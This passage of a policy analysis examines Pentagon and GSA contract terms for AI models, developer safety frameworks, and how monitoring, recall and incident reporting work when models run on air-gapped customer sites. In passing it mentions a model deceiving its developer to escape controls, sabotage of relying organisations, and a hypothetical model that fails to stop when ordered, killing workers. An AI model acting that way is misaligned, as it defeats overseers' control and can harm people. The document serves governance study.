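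The Department has not published the terms. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text, and asked whether the eight companies had accepted identical terms and whether any had received an offer that Anthropic had not. The terms probably differ among the companies. According to The Commercial Dispatch, a person familiar with one unnamed company's agreement told reporters that it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for uses consistent with constitutional rights. If the description is accurate, the standard wording still allows additions that resemble what Anthropic wanted.

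The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have shown a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. They may do so for default, which blames the company, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The memorandum doesn't force a developer to accept any particular clause, but a developer that repeatedly refuses terms now runs a greater risk of losing its contracts than one that refuses once.

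### Google's and xAI's terms

Google reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon in the last week of April. A source confirmed to Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use", and *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) describes it as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The details come from the technology news site The Information, and other outlets repeat its account.

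eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main restriction. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers who want to impose a duty usually write "shall" or "must", and "should" reads more like advice. The last phrase may also qualify both prohibitions, in which case the Department could conduct mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it appropriately. The contract language that eWeek quotes does not define "appropriate", and Warren asked Hegseth how the Department defines it in its own directive.

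Google also agreed that it has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The clause probably changes little in practice, because a developer has no way to veto an operation on a network it can't reach. But it would make it harder for Google to argue that the restriction on weapons gave it a say in a particular strike.

The most unusual term requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", as 9to5Google quotes it. If a filter blocked a military chemist who was studying nerve agents to protect troops from them, Google would have to help, whereas Anthropic chose to help when its model refused the CDC's legitimate work. The reports mention no test that a request must pass. The duty doesn't seem to cover refusals that Gemini learned in training, since those are neither settings nor filters, but the Department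 could ask Google for a retrained model under another clause.

In its statement, Google said it remained committed to the principle that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Nearly 600 of its employees had signed an open letter against the deal, Fortune (2026) reported. A similar protest in 2018 led Google to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, but this time its leaders did not back down.

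Google was still able to turn down work before signing a contract. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that accepts "any lawful use" terms can also decline such projects, but after it delivers a general-purpose model, it cannot keep that model out of a drone project run by another contractor.

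Less is known about xAI's terms. The company reached its classified deal in February, before OpenAI did, and Fortune reports that it also accepted "any lawful purpose" terms. Warren asked how those terms differed from the ones announced in May, after SpaceX took over the company. No outlet has reported a restriction like Google's in xAI's agreement.

### What the contract records contain

The Intercept's records come mostly from the prototype contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, before the disputes over classified networks. Under the published passages, the Pentagon could give all four companies test data for military uses, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on "DoD operational missions and threats". In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and forecast the risks of the next generation.

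These provisions give the developer some knowledge of military use without requiring a network connection. A company that has received test data for a targeting task knows that the Department is considering its model for targeting. But a briefing on a type of mission can't replace a record of what happened. Anthropic's contract included this provision, and its chief executive still could not say whether Claude had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

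The Intercept quotes no clause on who approves updates, what the developer may monitor or how the developer could end the agreement. The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's amendment may contain such terms.

### The General Services Administration's clause

Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), which circulated a draft clause for AI contracts in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have gone further than the Pentagon's wording. The contractor would have granted an irrevocable licence to use its system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract ran. The system could not have refused to answer on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though GSA said vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights.

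That exception would have treated safeguards in a separate classifier differently from those trained into the model. Suppose a vendor opposes ranking people by their political opinions, and an agency lawfully asks for such a ranking. The vendor would have to let the request through if a classifier enforced its policy, but the model could still refuse if it had learned to in training. A developer that cared about the limit would therefore have had a reason to train it into the weights, where the customer can't see it or test it separately as it could with a classifier.

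The draft also restricted monitoring. Vendors could let people read government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident, and had to keep a log of each case, visible to the government. The permitted reasons did not include searching for abuse by government users.

Other terms would have protected the customer from sudden changes. The contractor would have had to make reasonable efforts to keep the old version available alongside a new major version for at least 30 days. That would have helped the organisations in Facchini's audit. The government could also have run its own tests on the deployed system at any time, without having to show the vendor its test questions.

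After industry objected, GSA issued a second draft in June and a final clause in September. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June changes, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares them with the final text.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the licence covers | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract | Apparently as in June |
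| Vendor terms that conflict with the clause | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| When the government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Foreign models | Forbidden | Allowed, but contractors must favour American ones | Allowed, but contractors must favour American ones |

The narrower licence changes the second row's effect. Under the March draft, almost any usage policy would have conflicted with "any lawful Government purpose" and been overridden. Under the June version, a vendor's ban on autonomous weapons would not conflict with a contract to summarise tax records. A conflict would arise only if the agency had bought the model for a use the vendor forbids, which a careful vendor would notice before signing.

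GSA seems to have dropped the ban on policy-based refusals along with the broad licence. Neither Crowell & Moring's summary of the June draft nor FedScoop's article on the final clause, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, mentions it. FedScoop reports that the final clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven days of any material change that weakens a model's guardrails.

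GSA introduced the clause as a class deviation, which let it change its contracts immediately and leave formal rulemaking for later. The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It supplements the government's standard terms for commercial purchases, which already let the government cancel for its own convenience and require the contractor to keep working during a dispute. A developer that cut off a civilian agency's access over a disagreement about how the agency used the model would probably be in breach.

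### Tuned models and published weights

A customer can also reduce refusals by having the developer tune a model for its work, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The 2025 prototype contracts with all four companies aimed at "iterative refinement" of their models for areas including intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. The Intercept's papers also include a request for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected.

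Ownership of a tuned model is hard to divide. Under GSA's clause, the government owns what a contractor develops specifically for it, and the contractor keeps the underlying model. Some tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file, which the government could own outright. But that file works only with the original weights, so the government could not use it after the licence for those weights ends.

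Published weights avoid this problem because the Department can keep its copy whatever the developer later decides. Among the companies on the May list, Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and DW describes Reflection as a startup that makes open-source AI. Warren noted in July that Reflection had not yet released a model publicly, and asked why the Department had chosen it. The Department didn't name the models either company would supply in its release, so the move to published weights is still mostly a plan.

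The Department would still depend on the developer for the next version, which may be worse than its rivals' or may never appear. The Department also can't determine what a model will do just by having a copy. GSA's final clause exempts fully open models, whose code and training data are published along with their weights, from the foreign-control rules that contractors must pass on to suppliers, but not models with only their weights published. This distinction is sensible because training data offers at least some chance of finding out why a model behaves as it does.

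### The argument over removing the developer's say

Officials argue that a company should not be able to decide how an elected government fights, because its chief executive doesn't answer to voters. Company policies can also change. OpenAI's terms banned military use until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025. Commanders therefore can't plan around these policies, and critics can't rely on them to restrain the military.

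Emil Michael told CNBC on the day of the May agreements that relying on one company would have been irresponsible. That is a good reason to have several suppliers. With eight, the Department can move its work elsewhere when one refuses, so any single company's limits constrain it less. It then needs "any lawful use" from every supplier only if it wants to be sure that no use is off limits with any of them. Warren also feared that the Department was using the new deals to press Anthropic into giving up its restrictions.

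Critics answer that the other checks are weak. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that the Pentagon often hides from Congress and the public whether its use of AI follows the laws of war. It adds that the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor proprietary systems and has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on the risk to civilians. Google's protesting employees worried that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge because the work is classified.

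Anthropic's value as a check was limited because it could not see whether anyone broke its two prohibitions. Its contract did give it a reason to object before the work began, and its refusal in February led to a public argument, two lawsuits and most of what outsiders now know about Claude on classified networks. A supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" has no comparable occasion to object.

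An inspector with a clearance and access to the logs would be a much better check than a developer that cannot see them. Congress could require one, but Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI.

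## What safety policies and laws still ask of the developer

Besides their obligations under government contracts, developers have made promises to the public in safety frameworks, which describe how they will keep their most capable models from contributing to mass deaths or very large attacks. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have turned some of those promises into legal duties. Most of these duties assume that the developer can monitor how people use a model and intervene, which it can't do at an air-gapped site.

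### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, and all three work in roughly the same way. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities and must add safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, exemptions only for trusted users, and a continuing search for jailbreaks.

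Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists safety training, monitoring, user verification, account moderation and jailbreak patching. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. That framework relies on classifiers, human review and investigations after launch.

| Safeguard | Who can operate it at an air-gapped site |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The developer, before delivery |
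| Classifiers that run during use | The operator, with a copy from the developer |
| Verifying users and closing accounts | The customer |
| Reviewing and investigating use | The customer |
| Patching jailbreaks | The developer writes the patch and the operator installs it |
| Guarding the weights | The customer, perhaps with hardware protection from the developer |

The safeguards also depend on one another. Anthropic (2026) still displays an October 2024 plan on its policy page with four layers: access controls, classifiers that filter as the model answers, slower classifiers that check conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to retrain the faster layers using what the slower ones found. An air gap prevents this because nothing the slower classifiers find on site reaches Anthropic.

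The plan would also be expensive for a customer to copy. In one version, a model that needs little computing power scans everything and a stronger model examines whatever looks suspicious, so the customer would need enough computing power to run both alongside the model it bought. If a patch wasn't ready, Anthropic intended to tighten the instructions that accompany each request, but when the model runs on a customer's server, the operator writes those instructions.

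Developers sometimes leave gaps in their safeguards even on traffic they can see. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could count these exchanges and disclose the gap, but a developer would have no exchanges to count if an operator at a closed site made the same mistake.

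### Whether customer-hosted models are exempt

None of the three companies exempts government or customer-hosted models by name. Parts of their frameworks may still not apply to these models, because of how each company defines the models it reports on and how much it relaxes its requirements for trusted users.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its policy requires them to cover every "publicly deployed" model and some models that Anthropic uses internally. On a plain reading, Claude Gov fits neither category, because access is limited to people working in classified environments, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Anthropic's policy page describes the scope more broadly, as "all our deployed models". Anthropic could include Claude Gov voluntarily, and the policy lets it redact material for national security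 reasons.

The promise about classifiers has no such limit, because it depends on what a model can do and not on where it runs. But the monitoring on Claude Gov cannot block a prompt. If any Claude Gov model is past the weapons threshold, Anthropic presumably relies on the exemption for trusted users. When Anthropic introduced different safeguards for such users in 2024, it said it would require access controls and monitoring instead. The Pentagon and its contractors control both on Claude Gov. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said the Claude Gov models underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models, which it could do before delivery.

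Anthropic can best apply its policy to an air-gapped copy before it signs the contract. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Outsiders don't see these reviews, but about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

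The policy also covers models that might sabotage the organisations relying on them. Anthropic thinks this risk is most likely inside AI companies for now and may later apply to governments. It plans to describe its models' tendencies and its monitoring practices in Risk Reports, but it would have no monitoring results of its own for a copy on a classified network.

Google DeepMind allows itself more discretion. When it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk" than large public ones. This makes sense for misuse, because a few hundred vetted engineers are less likely to include someone who wants to poison people than the millions of users of a public service.

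The size of a site is a poor guide to the risk from theft, because a thief who copies the weights from the smallest site gets the same model as one who copies them from the largest. If each of 50 sites independently had a 1 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40 per cent. For models past its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends a security level whose measures may include background checks, teams that look for disloyal insiders and round-the-clock incident response. At a customer's site, someone other than the developer would have to carry out these measures, and the staff being checked would not be the developer's.

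OpenAI applies its governance framework to covered models it has deployed externally, with no exception for closed networks, and adjusts the safeguards to how it distributes the model. It also has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. For a copy like the one at Los Alamos, the reasoning could depend on nobody retraining the model, but OpenAI would not automatically learn if somebody did. OpenAI also acknowledges that it can't fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, and the scientists who could study them are its customers at the weapons laboratories.

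### GPT-6 Astra and access to dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal group advises and management decides. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities.

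On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Eleven days later it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also described work on monitoring and containing models at every stage of training. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests.

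To enforce this limit, OpenAI has to know who is sending a request, give approved people a different service from everyone else, and be able to revoke that access. A cloud company can do this for the developer, as AWS could for the few customers allowed to use Claude Mythos 5. When customers run the model themselves, the developer can only decide which customers get it.

If OpenAI approved a defence laboratory with 30 testers and delivered the unrestricted Astra to its servers, an administrator could give logins to 3,000 colleagues whom OpenAI had not approved. If OpenAI delivered the restricted version instead, the laboratory could remove the restrictions unless the hardware prevented it. A military customer that wants every new model within 30 days would also have little interest in a version that refuses requests.

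### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must assess and reduce such risks across the Union. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

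These duties don't depend on who administers the machines. The developer's duty to protect the model's "physical infrastructure" is hard to apply to a licensed copy, because that infrastructure is the customer's building.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, promising to monitor each model after release. The suggested methods are collecting user feedback, offering channels for reporting incidents, paying for reports of flaws, watching public forums, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Only the log analysis requires access to the model's traffic. A developer could therefore argue that the other methods satisfy the Code for an air-gapped copy, but they are the least likely to reveal anything there.

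Under its framework, OpenAI expects to detect incidents through automated monitoring, its employees, feedback from users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Automated alerts and online feedback forms cannot reach OpenAI from an air-gapped site, and journalists rarely hear what happens inside one. The most realistic source is a member of the customer's staff who contacts OpenAI from another computer, if the site's rules allow it. Mistral tries to ensure that it receives such reports by contractually requiring customers to report serious incidents within 48 hours.

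The framework also commits OpenAI to updating its report on a model sold in Europe if further training materially changes what the model can do. Customers who fine-tune their own copies could cause such a change without OpenAI knowing.

#### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. A system that also serves another purpose is still covered, and the preamble gives law enforcement and public security as examples. A ministry that ran one copy of a model for intelligence analysis and another for payroll could claim the exclusion only for the intelligence copy.

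The EU AI Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning products built on a model, while the systemic-risk duties apply to the model itself. If a developer already owes those duties because European businesses use Claude or Gemini, selling the same model to a defence ministry shouldn't release it from them. A special version made only for the ministry is a harder case, because the developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model that was never on the civilian market, and secrecy would make that argument difficult to test.

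### Recalling a model from an air-gapped site

The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before ordering a recall, the Commission would probably evaluate the model, which the Act lets it do through the developer's own interface. That would test the same weights that customers hold, but not the filters that a particular customer has kept or removed. The Commission may also hold talks with the developer and accept a binding promise to fix the fault instead of ordering a recall. At a closed site, the customer would still have to install the fix.

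Suppose the talks fail, and the Commission asks for a recall of a model that a Portuguese water company runs in an air-gapped data centre. A local contractor administers the machines, and the water company bought its licence through a reseller. The recall would involve these steps:

1. The developer stops selling the model and closes the download site. It can do this alone, within hours.
2. The developer switches off the model on its own service, and asks cloud companies to switch it off on theirs.
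3. The developer identifies everyone who holds a copy. For copies sold through a reseller, it may need the reseller's records.
4. The developer tells the water company to stop using the model.
5. The contractor shuts the model down, on the water company's instructions.
6. The contractor deletes the weights, the backups and any version tuned on the company's own data.
7. The water company certifies the deletion. The developer can send auditors if the contract allows it.

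The developer can complete the first step alone, complete the second on its own service, and send the message in the fourth. Every action that would stop the copy in Portugal depends on the water company and its contractor. They may hesitate because the model may be helping to run the water supply, and the fault that worried the Commission may have nothing to do with water.

The Commission addresses its request to the developer, so the water company could keep using the model without disobeying it. National regulators could order the company itself to take corrective action, because the Act gives them that power over those who use a risky AI system as well as those who sell it. They can also send an inspector into the data centre, which a foreign developer can't do without the customer's consent.

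It is also uncertain how much a developer must do to recall a model. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return, removal from service or disabling. If the same definition applies to models, a developer that warned every customer and pressed them to act might have complied even if one copy was still running. The Commission could reply that the developer had been negligent earlier, when it sold a copy without keeping any right to take it back. That is a good reason for clauses like Mistral's, which reserves the right to withdraw a model whose systemic risk becomes unacceptable. An expiring licence would be more effective, because the Portuguese copy would eventually stop working whatever the water company decided.

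### Reporting incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said this requirement formalized what it and other developers already did. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's approach more closely, but it gives developers much less time to report incidents.

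| | European Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer learns that its model was involved | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer learns or determines that an incident occurred |
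| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

All three reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. Suppose a model runs maintenance software at an isolated chemical plant. On 1 March it fails to stop when ordered and leaves a valve open, and two workers die. The plant's owner investigates, its security office clears a summary for release, and the developer learns of the accident on 20 April. If all three sets of rules apply, the New York report is due on 23 April, the European one on 30 April, because the Code allows ten days after a death, and the Californian one on 5 May. A developer that filed on those dates would meet every deadline, but regulators would receive the reports 53 to 65 days after the accident.

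If the owner never tells the developer about an incident, the developer does not have to report it. A developer that can't see incidents is therefore in a more comfortable legal position than one that monitors closely, unless it is later questioned about why it knew so little. The European rules are stricter, since the Act requires developers to keep track of incidents and the Code calls on them to look for incidents. California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and Anthropic has a separate framework for this purpose. The California law does not set a standard for how much a developer must be able to see, so a company could comply by publishing an honest account of a weak method.

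SB 53 still covers a model when the developer sells a copy of the weights, because the law counts making a model available to others for use, modification or copying as deployment. But its list of critical safety incidents is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk such as a biological weapon, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model from a customer's server, the European Code would call for a report within five days of the developer learning of a serious breach, but California might not require one.

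SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A lawful military operation that used a model in a cyberattack would therefore probably not be a reportable incident under that heading, however much damage it did. As in the Pentagon's contracts, the test is whether the government's use was legal.

According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 draft of a state bill required developers only to disclose information about their ability to shut down models they controlled. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep that ability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. That requirement also applied only to models the developer controlled, so it would not have covered a copy on a customer's isolated server.

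A developer that finds a dangerous fault on its own service knows which customers received the same version for closed deployment. It could usefully add to its report to the regulator that those copies exist and that it can't tell whether the fault has caused harm there. The European Code calls for a description of the model's involvement and the developer's response, which leaves room for this. Such a statement may be impossible for copies on classified networks, because secrecy rules could stop the developer's cleared staff from telling a state regulator anything.
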